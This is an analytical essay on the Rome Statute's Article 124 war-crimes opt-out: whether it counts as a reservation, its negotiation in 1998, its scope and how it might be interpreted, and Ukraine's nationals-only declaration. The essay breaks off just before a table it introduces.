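# Time-limited opt-outs in treaties that forbid reservations

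## Reservations, bans on reservations, and opt-outs written into the treaty

Article 124 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998), the treaty that created the Court, allows a state to declare when it joins that it does not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals or on its territory. The declaration lasts seven years from the day the Statute enters into force for that state, which can withdraw it sooner but cannot renew it. When it expires, the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes automatically applies to that state as it does to any other member. The rest of the Statute binds the state from the first day.

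Such a statement is an opt-out declaration, which a state uses to decline a named obligation or jurisdiction, as the treaty's own text permits. Many treaties contain such clauses, but Article 124 is unusual because it is temporary and belongs to a treaty that otherwise forbids reservations. Its drafters faced the old problem of how to attract some of the most important states, which tend to stay out of strict treaties, without loosening the terms so much that members owe little. A temporary opt-out is meant to limit the looseness to a few years. The problem would be acute for a treaty on advanced AI, which would achieve little without the United States and China, since either might accept most of the text but balk at one duty.

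Any state that joins the Court today can still use Article 124. Member states adopted an amendment to delete it on 26 November 2015, but the depositary's status page, the United Nations' *Amendment to article 124 of the Rome Statute*, lists that amendment as not yet in force, and Ukraine used the article in 2024. The Court's own edition of the Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) can easily mislead readers because it prints the number 124 with no text beneath it and a footnote recording the deletion. Only a note at the front explains that the edition is an informal consolidation of all adopted amendments, whether or not they have taken effect.

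### What a reservation is, and what a ban does

The rules on reservations come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how treaties work. Article 2(1)(d) defines a reservation as a one-sided statement that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty and that aims to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions as they apply to that state. For example, if a treaty obliges its members to admit inspectors and to take their disputes to arbitration, a government that wants the inspections but not the arbitration might make a reservation by ratifying with a note that the arbitration article does not bind it. The definition covers such a statement "however phrased or named", so it is still a reservation if the state calls it a declaration or an understanding.

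Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or, in all other cases, it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The other parties may usually accept or object to a permitted reservation, and twelve months of silence counts as acceptance. If a party objects, the treaty still enters into force between the two states unless the objecting state clearly says otherwise. A reservation does not expire automatically. The state that made it may withdraw it at any time, but the Vienna rules never require it to.

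Article 120 of the Rome Statute bans reservations: "No reservations may be made to this Statute." For the consequences of such a ban, lawyers turn to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies and develops international law. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) reproduces the Commission's guidelines. A prohibited reservation is void, even if another state accepts it. The state that made it normally remains a party and is bound by the whole treaty, unless it has shown that it did not mean to be bound without its reservation. Under guideline 1.3.3, a statement attached to the ratification of a treaty that bans reservations is presumed not to be a reservation but something lesser, such as an interpretation of a term, unless it in fact aims to exclude the effect of a provision. A reluctant government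 therefore has to accept the whole treaty, stay out, or use an opt-out that the negotiators wrote into the text.

### How the Court gets jurisdiction

An Article 124 declaration holds back part of the jurisdiction that a state otherwise accepts by joining the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*. Under Article 12(1), a state that joins accepts the Court's jurisdiction to try individuals for four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. When a member state refers a situation to the prosecutor, or the prosecutor opens an investigation independently, Article 12(2) requires the consent of either the state where the conduct took place or the accused's state of nationality. A soldier from a non-member can therefore come before the Court for acts on a member's territory. A non-member can also consent for the crime in question by lodging a declaration under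 Article 12(3). The Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, can refer a situation to the prosecutor without either state's consent. Aggression has narrower rules, and unless the Security Council refers the situation, the Court cannot try aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory.

### Whether an Article 124 declaration is a reservation

An Article 124 declaration looks much like a reservation under the Vienna definition. A state makes it unilaterally when it joins the treaty, and it excludes part of the effect of Article 12(1) for that state. Yet Article 120 of the same treaty forbids all reservations.

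Under guideline 1.1.6 of the International Law Commission's 2011 Guide to Practice, a statement counts as "a reservation expressly authorized by the treaty" if a state makes it on joining, under a clause that expressly lets parties exclude or modify certain provisions. The guideline names no treaty, but a footnote to the commentary on an earlier draft (International Law Commission, 2000) mentions Article 124. The Commission gave the Rome Statute as an example of a treaty that bans reservations yet allows statements of this sort. It did not regard the wording as decisive, and attributed it to "terminological vagueness" more than to any deliberate choice of legal effect. The footnote offers no evidence from the negotiations for this explanation, but the explanation is plausible because the article first appeared in a draft on the last morning of the conference.

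The same commentary acknowledges that the classification is controversial and sets out at length the case of the main dissenter, the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO has refused reservations to its conventions since its earliest years. In the 1920s it told Poland, India and Cuba that they could not ratify with reservations, and in 1989 it declined to register a ratification by Belize for the same reason. It argues that because delegates of employers and workers adopt the conventions alongside governments, governments cannot later agree among themselves to narrow them. But many ILO conventions let a state exclude named parts by declaration. The ILO has always held that such declarations are "in no way comparable to reservations", because the conference approved the exclusion as part of the convention and a state that uses it is applying the text as adopted.

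By the same reasoning, Article 124 of the Rome Statute is a separate opt-out that Article 120's ban on reservations does not cover. *Part 13 Final Clauses*, a commentary chapter on Article 120, similarly describes the Statute as prohibiting reservations as such while authorising certain declarations.

The International Law Commission disagreed, replying that labour conventions are still treaties between states, regardless of who takes part in the conference that adopts them. More importantly, the Vienna Convention refers to "specified" reservations and to reservations "expressly authorized by a treaty", phrases that would be largely redundant if permission in the text stopped a statement from being a reservation. Some of the Commission's members also had doubts, and asked how a statement could be a reservation if no other party may object to it. The Commission answered that the other parties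 had accepted it in advance by agreeing to the clause.

In 2009 two diplomats, Angela Nworgu of Nigeria and Marcelo Böhlke of Brazil, prepared a discussion paper for the member states' review of Article 124. The paper, reprinted in the Assembly of States Parties' *Chair's Background paper on Article 124* (2015), records an argument by "some" that the article's partial exclusion of jurisdiction runs counter to the ban on reservations in Article 120 and to the spirit of the Court. The argument is legally weak, because the two articles belong to the same treaty and have the same rank, and a general ban does not cancel a specific permission that the same negotiators adopted on the same day. It is stronger as a complaint about policy, because a member that declares under Article 124 temporarily gets much of what a reservation would have given it.

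The Commission's reading of the definition is more convincing. The Vienna test depends on what a statement does and when the state makes it, and an Article 124 declaration meets both conditions. But the classification does not bind states. When introducing the finished Guide, the International Law Commission (2011) described it as "by no means binding" and accepted that states may agree to set its rules aside. Negotiators who want their opt-out to count as something other than a reservation can say so in the treaty. The Hague convention on taking evidence abroad does the opposite. It lets a state exclude certain provisions and then adds that "no other reservation" is permitted, which makes clear that the exclusion is itself a reservation.

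### What turns on the label

Whether a declaration under Article 124 is an authorised reservation or a separate opt-out makes little difference if it stays within the article's terms. It is valid either way, and it does not need the other members' acceptance. Even if it is a reservation, Article 20(1) of the Vienna Convention does not require acceptance of reservations that a treaty expressly authorises.

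Treating an opt-out as a reservation might have caused a problem with reciprocity, because an ordinary reservation works in both directions. If one state excludes an arbitration clause, its partners need not arbitrate with it either. Applied mechanically to the Rome Statute, this rule would mean that a declaration by France loosened every other member's obligations in its dealings with France. Guideline 4.2.5 of the 2011 Guide to Practice prevents that result for obligations which, by their nature, do not run reciprocally between pairs of states. Accepting a court's power to try individuals is probably an obligation of this kind, so the other members' acceptance should be unaffected whether the declaration is called a reservation or an opt-out.

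The distinction between a reservation and an authorised opt-out matters much more when a declaration goes beyond the clause. A state might join the Court and declare that it rejects jurisdiction over war crimes for ten years, or over crimes against humanity as well. Article 124 allows an opt-out only for war crimes and only for seven years. Under the Commission's guidelines, the excess is a reservation because it aims to exclude a provision, and Article 120 makes it void. The state would then ordinarily be a full member without the benefit of the excess, which is presumably what it wanted to avoid. France and Colombia, the first two states to use the article, kept close to its wording and raised no such question. A ban on reservations is therefore useful even in a treaty with an opt-out, because it stops states from extending the opt-out beyond its terms.

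### The settings of an opt-out clause

An opt-out clause combines several choices, and a drafter can change one without changing the others. The Rome Statute's second opt-out, in Article 15 *bis*(4), covers the crime of aggression and differs from the first in nearly all of these choices.

| Setting | Question for the drafter | War crimes (Article 124) | Aggression (Article 15 *bis*(4)) |
|---|---|---|---|
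| Scope | Which obligation can a state decline, and for whose conduct? | Jurisdiction over war crimes by its nationals or on its territory | Jurisdiction over aggression arising from its own act of aggression |
| Moment of declaring | When may a state declare? | Only on becoming a party | Any time before the act of aggression |
| Length | How long is the window, and when does it start? | Seven years from entry into force for that state | No limit |
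| Renewal | Can the state extend the window or declare again? | No | No need, as nothing expires |
| Early withdrawal | Can the state give up the opt-out sooner? | At any time | At any time; the state must consider doing so within three years |
| Duties during the window | What does the state owe meanwhile? | The rest of the Statute; no special duties | The rest of the Statute; no special duties beyond that review |
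| Expiry | What happens at the end, and does the state have to act? | Jurisdiction over war crimes begins automatically | No expiry |

A time-limited opt-out needs a starting date as well as a length, and the choice of date can delay its expiry by years. France made its declaration in June 2000, according to the Assembly of States Parties, but its seven years began only when the Statute entered into force on 1 July 2002. The drafters counted the period from the Statute's entry into force for each state, which kept the same opt-out available to states that joined later. If they had counted from the date the Statute first entered into force, the period would have ended long before a state joining in 2024 could use it.

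Article 124 contains no ban on renewal, but the 2009 paper described the declaration as non-renewable. A state can make the declaration only "on becoming a party", so a state that is already a party can no longer do so. Timing also affects the dispute over how to label such declarations. Guideline 1.1.6 covers statements that a state makes as it joins a treaty, so its wording does not cover an aggression declaration that a member lodges years later, although that declaration has much the same effect for aggression as an Article 124 declaration has for war crimes.

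Drafters can easily leave the last two settings, a state's duties during the opt-out and the effects of its expiry, incomplete. Article 124 imposes no particular duties on a declaring state during its seven years. The state need not report on its armed forces, prepare its courts or explain why it wants the delay. A clause that required these things would be a different bargain, even if every other setting stayed the same. A treaty also has to settle whether the excluded provisions apply to acts committed during the opt-out once it expires, which Article 124 does not expressly address.

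## How the Rome Conference settled on war crimes and seven years

Delegations from 160 states met in Rome from 15 June to 17 July 1998 to negotiate the Statute. One of their hardest disputes was about how states would consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Some delegations wanted every state that joined to accept it for all the main crimes at once, which negotiators called automatic jurisdiction. Others wanted states to consent crime by crime, or even case by case. The opt-out for war crimes came out of this dispute, and its terms fall between those of two earlier proposals, one British and one German.

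### What France and the United States wanted

Delegations disagreed over automatic jurisdiction in the debate of 9 July, according to the official records of the conference, the United Nations' *Diplomatic Conference of Plenipotentiaries on the Establishment of an International Criminal Court* (2002). More than twenty delegations, including Britain's, supported it for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Jordan's delegate warned that a system of state consent might be fatal to the Court. France, the United States, Russia, China and India all resisted automatic jurisdiction to some degree.

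The American delegation, led by David Scheffer, accepted automatic jurisdiction only for genocide and proposed that each member state choose whether to accept jurisdiction over crimes against humanity and war crimes. It also proposed that the Court not try a non-member's national without that state's consent, unless the Security Council had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Scheffer said his delegation would seriously consider recommending that the United States sign if the conference accepted this package.

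France asked for less, as its delegate accepted mandatory jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity and aggression, and wanted the consent of the accused's own state only for war crimes. But Onysiia Syniuk, a legal analyst at the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, writes in *Declaration under Article 124 of the Rome Statute* (2025) that France and the United States both insisted on such consent for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The official record is better evidence of what France sought on 9 July. However, France also backed a British proposal that covered both categories, so the two accounts may describe different moments in the negotiation.

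Syniuk adds that both governments said they needed time to assess how the Court would operate. A temporary exemption could meet that request but not the American demand for a lasting say over the trial of American nationals, which helps to explain why the final text suited France much better than the United States.

The French government had peacekeepers abroad and feared that hostile parties would accuse them of war crimes for political reasons. The definitions of the crimes help to explain why it worried mainly about war crimes. A crime against humanity has to form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which a peacekeeping contingent is unlikely to mount, whereas a war crime can be a single act by a single soldier. The Statute gives the Court jurisdiction over war crimes "in particular" when they are part of a plan, a policy or a large-scale pattern, so the Court can also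 hear isolated cases. On the last night of the conference, Turkey complained that the Court should hear only war crimes that belonged to a policy or a series. That limit would have given France less to fear. The Statute does require the Court to turn away cases that are not grave enough, but the Court itself decides which those are.

### The British and German proposals

All five permanent members of the Security Council supported the British proposal. It would have put the exemption in an optional protocol, a separate agreement that hesitant states could ratify alongside the Statute. The Statute itself would have contained no exception, which may explain how Britain could sponsor the proposal after speaking in favor of automatic jurisdiction. Two days before the conference ended, Germany offered a much smaller exemption. Syniuk describes the adopted text as the German proposal, modified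 to attract more of the doubtful states, especially France.

| Term | British proposal | German proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Optional protocol to the Statute | Declaration by a member state | Declaration on joining, withdrawable at any time |
| Crimes covered | War crimes and crimes against humanity | War crimes, either all of them or those the state selects | War crimes as a whole |
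| Length | Ten years | Three years | Seven years from the Statute's entry into force for that state |
| Extension | By simple majority in the Assembly of States Parties | None | None |

The German proposal prevailed on scope and renewal. The Court had jurisdiction over crimes against humanity for every member from the first day. This was important because many of the worst acts in a war, such as the mass killing or deportation of civilians, can also qualify as crimes against humanity, and a declaration gives no protection against that charge. The ban on extension was just as important. Under the British proposal, a simple majority of the Assembly could have prolonged the protocol, and the states that relied on it could have lobbied for an extension every time it neared its end. Ten years might then have become twenty without an amendment to the Statute.

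The hesitant states did better on length. Seven years is more than twice the three that Germany offered and slightly above the midpoint between that and the ten-year proposal. None of the delegates who spoke about the clause after the vote explained the figure, but it matches another period in the Statute. Article 123 calls for a conference to review the treaty seven years after its entry into force, and Article 124 requires that conference to review the opt-out. A founding member that made a declaration would therefore have had until roughly the time of the review to watch the Court at work. This explanation is an inference, and bargaining between three and ten years could also have produced seven.

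The adopted text also dropped the German provision that let a state exclude particular war crimes. A government worried about a single disputed offence could have excluded that one and accepted the rest, but under Article 124 it must exclude all war crimes or none. The German version would have left less conduct outside the Court's reach, although a state might have hesitated to name particular crimes because doing so would suggest it expected its soldiers to be accused of them.

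### The last day

The clause first appeared on the morning of 17 July, the last day of the conference, as Article 111 *bis* of the draft Statute. The Assembly of States Parties notes that the conference recorded delegations' positions on the clause only after they had adopted the Statute. Lawyers who disagree about what a declaration does therefore have almost no official debate to consult.

Delegations had the rest of the day to study the clause. Philippe Kirsch of Canada chaired the Committee of the Whole, where delegations negotiated the text. That evening he presented the draft as a single package whose balance they should not disturb. India and the United States tried to amend other parts of the draft. Each time, Norway moved that the committee take no action, and its motions passed by 114 votes to 16 and by 113 to 17. The final plenary opened at 10.35 p.m. and adopted the Statute by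 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. Singapore, which abstained, complained that negotiations without many of the small states had produced compromises "at the eleventh hour", and that it had been unable to study the new jurisdiction provisions properly.

Few of the delegates who spoke after the vote mentioned Article 111 *bis*, and most of those who did were unhappy with it. Belgium, which had voted for the Statute, called the article a "disturbing juridical construct". The Philippines, also in favour, listed it among the Statute's weaknesses, describing it as an "option of reservations" on war crimes. According to the United Nations press release on the final session, *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998), Sierra Leone was disappointed that the opt-out covered both international and internal wars. The official summary of Sierra Leone's speech omits the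 remark. The International Committee of the Red Cross observed that even a member could now rule out the Court's jurisdiction over war criminals, if only for a time. Amnesty International promised to expose and shame any state that was considering the opt-out.

Japan's delegate was pleased and claimed the idea as his country's own. He said Japan had sought a transitional regime for the Court's early years so that states could gain confidence in its impartiality through experience. France said it would sign the Statute and play its full part under all the provisions, including Article 111 *bis* "if the time came". Mexico, which had abstained, said it might have to use the clause because it objected to the drafting of the war crimes article, and it regretted the ban on reservations. Mexico's interest suggests that the clause could appeal to states that objected to the law itself, as well as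 to those that wanted time to observe the Court.

### The American complaint about non-members

The United States voted against the Statute. Scheffer told the Committee of the Whole on the last evening that the draft lacked "the necessary opt-out provision to attract many States", even though it already contained an opt-out clause, Article 111 *bis*. That clause covered only one of the two categories that the British proposal would have exempted, and it offered nothing to a state that did not join.

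The second gap led to his most pointed objection. He argued that the Statute would put members in a privileged position, because the Court could prosecute the nationals of non-members while members shielded their own from prosecution for the same crimes. China's delegate similarly said that the draft placed heavier obligations on non-members than on members.

Suppose French and American soldiers serve together in a country that has joined the Court without making a declaration, and one soldier from each force is accused of the same war crime. Under Article 12(2), the Court can try the American because the host country has accepted its jurisdiction. If France has made an Article 124 declaration, the French soldier may be outside the Court's jurisdiction for seven years, although lawyers dispute whether a declaration protects a state's nationals in a country that has accepted that jurisdiction.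 The United States cannot obtain the same protection without joining the Court.

Scheffer, the head of the American delegation, saw the example as a real risk. *Jurisdictional Aspects of the Rome Statute for the New International Criminal Court* (McCormack and Robertson, 1999) reproduces at length a statement in which he called it untenable to expose "the largest deployed military force in the world" to a court that the United States had not joined. He said that no ally had nearly as many troops abroad, and that a host country outside the treaty could create the same exposure by consenting to the Court's jurisdiction for a particular case.

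Article 12 supports the claim that American soldiers were exposed, but gives less support to the claim that members were privileged. A member's nationals are subject to the Court's jurisdiction for genocide and crimes against humanity from the first day of membership, whether they act at home or abroad. If their government makes no declaration, the same is true of war crimes. A non-member's nationals are subject to it only for acts in a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, or after a Security Council referral, which the United States can veto. The advantage Scheffer described is therefore limited to members that make a declaration, and it covers only war crimes for seven years.

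The opt-out did not create the exposure either. If the conference had deleted Article 111 *bis*, the French soldier in the example would have lost any protection and the American would have been no safer. Scheffer's amendments therefore sought to change Article 12 instead. The first would have removed the words "one or more of", so that the Court needed the consent of both the territorial state and the accused's own state. Marler (2000), in *The International Criminal Court*, explains that a rule requiring the accused's government to consent had little chance because governments usually prefer to try their own nationals at home or not at all, so the Court would rarely have had a case. A narrower American proposal would have required consent only for official acts that the accused's state acknowledged as its own. Marler doubts that it was much narrower, because prosecutions for international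 crimes often concern such acts. The conference never voted on the merits of either amendment, since Norway's motion disposed of both.

Scheffer also argued that the Statute broke a basic rule of treaty law by imposing the Court's jurisdiction on states that had not accepted it. The usual answer is that a country can already try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and by joining the Court it lets an international body do the same. Article 12 puts the individual at risk of trial but places no duty on their government. American courts would also have the first claim to any case, because the Court must stand aside when a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting. McCormack and Robertson report that this safeguard did not satisfy the United States. That is understandable, since the Court itself decides whether a national investigation is genuine.

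The complaint accurately describes any opt-out that only members can use, which makes joining safer without changing the risks of staying out. Negotiators may want that effect because it gives a hesitant government a reason to join, but it looks like a penalty to a government that has already decided to stay out. The United States could have had the same seven years by joining with a declaration. But its soldiers would have faced the Court's full jurisdiction over war crimes afterward, and its objection was never only about timing.

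### Whether the Statute depended on the clause

The critics' charge that the clause contradicts the ban on reservations is legally weak, and the debates in Rome also show that the ban and the opt-out met different demands. Mexico, Turkey, Pakistan and the Arab states wanted some freedom to make reservations, and the Arab group warned that the ban would be an obstacle to joining. The conference refused them a general right to make reservations and conceded a single exemption, limited to war crimes and to seven years.

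Defenders of the clause reply that the Statute might not have existed without it. The 2009 discussion paper that the Assembly of States Parties reprinted calls the clause a compromise that allowed the Statute to be adopted and enter into force by accommodating states concerned about how the Court would function. It concedes that many delegations had not expected this outcome.

Taken literally, the claim about adoption is hard to reconcile with the vote. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting. The vote was 120 to 7, so 36 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat the Statute. France and a few like-minded states could not have done that alone. Entry into force required 60 ratifications, far more than the few governments that showed interest in the clause.

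The vote came at the end of the bargaining, however, and the totals might have been different if the package had collapsed earlier in the week. Defenders of the clause can more plausibly make the modest claim that it helped to secure the support of France, a permanent member of the Security Council with troops abroad, when the United States and China were about to vote against. Even then, it was one of several concessions. The final text also gave France versions of two other things it had wanted, judicial control over the prosecutor's power to open investigations and a Security Council power to suspend proceedings. How much the opt-out contributed to France's eventual decision to join is a separate question.

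How much harm the concession would do was also uncertain in 1998. Human rights organisations expected it to block many prosecutions. Marler, writing before the Court existed, thought it might weaken the Court somewhat but would prevent fewer cases than they feared.

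## What a declaration suspends and what stays in force

How much an Article 124 declaration weakens the Court depends on one long sentence that most delegates in Rome first saw on the last day of the conference. The wording makes most of the effects clear, but not whether a declaration protects a state's soldiers serving in another member's territory, or whether a state can protect its own nationals while leaving foreigners in its territory open to prosecution. Both questions became urgent when Ukraine joined the Court during a war.

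### The wording, phrase by phrase

The sentence's opening words, "Notwithstanding article 12, paragraphs 1 and 2", identify the rules that a declaration displaces. Under paragraph 1, a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction by joining. Paragraph 2 allows the Court to act if the territorial state or the accused's state is a member. A declaring state is still a member, so without the reference to paragraph 2 its membership alone would satisfy that test. The sentence does not refer to paragraph 3, under which a non-member can accept the Court's jurisdiction, or to Article 13(b), which covers referrals by the Security Council.

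Hans-Peter Kaul, who was acting head of the German delegation in Rome, describes the exception in *Preconditions to Exercise of Jurisdiction* as a limited, one-time departure from Article 12(1) that leaves automatic jurisdiction intact in principle.

The seven years run from the Statute's entry into force for the declaring state, so a declaration applies only to later acts. This matters only for the minority of new members that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction before joining. In those cases, the Court keeps whatever jurisdiction it already had over earlier war crimes.

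The opt-out covers "the category of crimes referred to in article 8", meaning all war crimes. Because it applies to a category of crime and not to particular conduct, the prosecutor's choice of charge can decide whether the Court may hear a case. In 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, its chief of the general staff, over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The warrants allege both war crimes and crimes against humanity (Koval and Soldatenko, 2024, *Why Is Ukraine Ratifying the Rome Statute With an Article 124 Caveat?*). If a declaration had covered the two men, the prosecutor could have dropped the war crimes charges and kept those for crimes against humanity. The opt-out matters most for isolated war crimes, such as a single unlawful strike or the killing of one prisoner.

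A declaration has no effect on the Court's jurisdiction over genocide and crimes against humanity, and aggression has its own opt-out. The declaring state must also cooperate with the Court like any other member, including by surrendering suspects and supplying evidence. The depositary's notification of Ukraine's ratification of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* records both the opt-out and Ukraine's declaration that the Court may send requests for cooperation through diplomatic channels or directly to the Prosecutor General or the Ministry of Justice, in Ukrainian or with a translation.

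Joining the Court made Ukraine's duty to cooperate with it more effective. Koval and Soldatenko explain that Ukraine had earlier accepted the Court's jurisdiction through parliamentary resolutions, which gave Ukrainian officials no basis in domestic law for handing over suspects. Ratification made the whole Statute part of Ukrainian law, so a Ukrainian officer accused of a crime against humanity should now be easier to transfer to The Hague, despite the declaration. The duty also extends to the Court's other investigations, so Ukraine would have to act on a warrant for an Israeli official.

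A declaration suspends only the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes, and the laws of war continue to apply in full. In Just Security's *Unforced Error* (2024), Tom Dannenbaum, a law professor at Tufts University, points out that the Geneva Conventions oblige a state to investigate and prosecute its nationals' war crimes whether or not it belongs to the Court. Other states, including the enemy, can also prosecute them.

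The Court must already leave cases to national courts when a government genuinely prosecutes its own soldiers, so the declaration's extra protection matters when the state does not investigate, or when the Court's judges would find that its investigation was not genuine. Human Rights Watch (2024) therefore urged Ukraine to drop the limitation, warning that it could shield war criminals. Koval and Soldatenko give more sympathetic reasons for wanting it. Ukrainian courts already have more war crimes cases than they can handle and may be unable to examine every targeting decision. National and international judges can also disagree in good faith about whether a strike was proportionate.

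### Referrals by the Security Council

A declaration probably gives no protection if the Security Council refers a situation to the Court. Article 124 makes an exception to Article 12(1) and to the consent rule in Article 12(2), and a referral relies on neither. Wagner explains in *ICC Jurisdiction* (2003) that a Council referral removes the nationality and territory requirements, which leaves the Court's jurisdiction over persons virtually unlimited in law. Case Matrix Network's online commentary on Article 12 likewise treats a referral as the only way to override state sovereignty under the Statute.

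A Security Council referral does not depend on a state's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The Council referred the situations in Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, although neither Sudan nor Libya had joined the Court. A defence lawyer could still argue that a declaration blocks referrals over war crimes, because the declaring state "does not accept the jurisdiction of the Court" over them and these words contain no exception for referrals. But it would be odd if a state could escape a referral by joining with a declaration when it could not escape one by staying out. No referral has yet involved a declaring state, so the judges have not had to decide the point.

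The risk of a referral depends in practice on who holds a veto. France could have blocked any referral aimed at its own soldiers, but Colombia had no veto. In Ukraine's case, as Dannenbaum notes, Russia's veto rules out a referral. This protects Ukrainians as well as Russians from this route.

### When another state has consented

Suppose that in 2004 someone had accused a French peacekeeper in Bosnia of shooting a prisoner. France had a declaration in force at the time, while Bosnia had joined the Court without one. Article 12(2) requires the consent of only one of the two states, and Bosnia had given it.

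On the full-bar reading, the Court could not have tried the soldier, because France's declaration would have barred it from trying French nationals for war crimes committed anywhere, even with Bosnia's consent. On the own-consent reading, the Court could have tried him, because France had withheld only its own consent and Bosnia's was enough.

If the shooting had happened in a country that had not joined the Court, the Court normally could not have tried the soldier under either reading. France's membership would have been the only basis for a case, and the declaration removed that basis. The two readings would differ again if that country then accepted the Court's jurisdiction under Article 12(3).

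Under the own-consent reading, a declaration therefore gives peacekeepers little protection. It protects soldiers at home, where peacekeepers do not serve, and in countries that have not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In a host country that belongs to the Court, a French soldier would be no better protected than an American one. Elsewhere, the host government could end his protection by joining the Court or accepting its jurisdiction for a particular situation, and the protection would shrink as more countries joined.

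That mismatch is a good argument for the full-bar reading. Andreas Zimmermann, who wrote the entry on Article 124 in a standard commentary on the Statute, calls this reading the "negative understanding" and thinks the drafting history clearly supports it. Kevin Jon Heller, an adviser on war crimes to the Court's prosecutor, quotes the passage in Opinio Juris' *Legal Issues Regarding Ukraine's Potential Art. 124 Declaration* (2024). Dannenbaum also considers it fairly clear that states included the article to block jurisdiction over their nationals completely, although he questions how much weight their intention deserves.

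Syniuk is less sure about the history. The states that wanted the broadest exemption did not get it, because the drafters based the article on Germany's narrower proposal, and other delegations opposed any exemption. She concludes that the drafters were seeking a balance and that it is hard to draw a definite answer from the record about the effect of a declaration. The objection has some force, since the delegations that accepted the compromise need not have shared the aims of those that demanded an exemption.

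The wording better supports the own-consent reading, or "positive understanding". Gureghian Hall (2024), in *ICC Jurisdiction in Ukraine and Article 124*, observes that under Article 124 a state "does not accept" jurisdiction, whereas Article 15 *bis*(5), on aggression by non-members, provides that the Court "shall not exercise" it. Member states adopted the latter in 2010, so on its own it is weak evidence of what negotiators meant in 1998. But the original Statute also uses "shall not exercise" in Article 121(5), on members that do not accept an amendment to the list of crimes, so the drafters in Rome knew how to bar the Court outright and used different words in Article 124.

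The reference to Article 12(2) is necessary on either reading, so it does not favour either one. That paragraph lets the Court rely on a single state's consent. Without the reference, a declaring state's own membership would satisfy paragraph 2, and the declaration would achieve nothing.

Taken literally, the full-bar reading also has the awkward consequence that a declaration would shield other members' citizens who commit war crimes on the declaring state's territory. If a German soldier had committed a war crime in France in 2004, the French declaration would have stopped the Court from trying him, even though Germany had accepted its jurisdiction in full. Nobody at the Rome conference is known to have asked for one member's declaration to override another's consent in this way.

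Dannenbaum adds that members have since agreed by consensus to delete the article, which weakens any appeal to the wishes of its original sponsors. This helps the argument only a little, since a member may have supported deletion because it feared that a declaration barred the Court completely, as Dannenbaum partly concedes.

The own-consent reading is somewhat stronger, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties ranks ordinary meaning above drafting history, and there is little drafting history here. But no court has ruled on the question, and a government could not safely promise its troops either result.

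### Whether a state can exclude its nationals alone

France and Colombia each excluded war crimes committed by their nationals or on their territory, while Ukraine excluded only those committed by its nationals. According to the depositary's notification, for seven years Ukraine will not accept the Court's jurisdiction over crimes under Article 8 when "it is likely that the crime was committed by its nationals". The declaration took effect on 1 January 2025, when the Statute entered into force for Ukraine.

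The omission was essential for Ukraine, because an exclusion based on territory protects everyone who fights there, including an invading army. If Ukraine had copied the French text, it would have refused jurisdiction over Russian war crimes in Ukraine as well as over its own soldiers' crimes. Ukraine also wrote "likely" where Article 124 has "alleged". The change could cause trouble if the attacker's nationality is disputed, because someone would have to decide what is likely before the Court could proceed.

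Article 124 refers to crimes committed "by its nationals or on its territory". Dannenbaum sets out two ways to read this phrase. Under the first, a state may exclude crimes by its nationals, crimes on its territory, or both. Under the second, it must exclude both or neither.

Zimmermann accepts the first interpretation. He argues that the drafters would have written "either/or" if they had meant the alternatives to be mutually exclusive, so a state can choose one or combine them. According to Koval and Soldatenko, Ukraine's government advisers also rely on the word "or". Syniuk, who criticises the declaration on other grounds, also finds too little support for the claim that a state has no choice, because the text contains no such restriction.

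Heller cannot see how Zimmermann can hold his own reading of "or" and also favour the full-bar reading, because Heller takes the full-bar reading to mean that a state must exclude both its nationals and its territory. But the two readings are compatible because they concern different issues. The full-bar reading concerns what happens when another state has consented to a case that the declaration covers, while Zimmermann's reading of "or" concerns which cases a state may choose to cover. Zimmermann also writes that a declaration bars the Court "within the limits of its content", which leaves room for a declaration narrower than France's.

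Heller's argument for the package rests instead on the principle that the Court investigates whole situations and does not let a state single out one side of a conflict. When Uganda tried to refer only the crimes of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, the prosecutor replied that he would examine crimes by any group in northern Uganda. The Court's Presidency then assigned the entire "situation in Uganda" to the judges. In the case of Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, a Pre-Trial Chamber held in 2012 that a non-member can choose whether to accept jurisdiction but cannot tailor its scope. The Chamber cited rule 44 of the Court's procedural rules. States had adopted that rule to prevent non-members from using the Court selectively against their opponents. Heller thinks the same judges would be highly unlikely to let a new member expose its enemy's soldiers to prosecution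 while shielding its own.

Dannenbaum reaches the same conclusion from the structure of the Statute. He argues that a state that joins accepts jurisdiction over crimes by its nationals and crimes on its territory together, so a declaration should suspend both, as the French and Colombian declarations did. He adds that a one-sided exclusion would undermine the rule of law. *Ukraine and Article 124 Rome Statute* (2025), an article in the *International Criminal Law Review*, raises a similar concern about "group-based selectivity", meaning justice that applies to one group in a conflict but not the other.

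The comparison with rule 44 is imperfect, because the rule prevents a non-member from accepting jurisdiction over only some crimes, which Article 124 allows a new member to do. Still, excluding war crimes as a category affects both sides in a war, unlike excluding one side's nationals. Syniuk herself notes that it would make little sense for the Court to have wider powers over non-members than over states that have fully joined. Two declarations that the Court never had to apply are also weak evidence that states lack a choice. The text supports Ukraine's position, while the Court's general approach supports Heller and Dannenbaum's.

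The answer interacts with the dispute over consent. The table shows whether the Court could try a soldier for a war crime committed since 1 January 2025 if its jurisdiction rested only on Ukraine's membership. The last column assumes the Court would treat the declaration as covering Ukraine's territory too.

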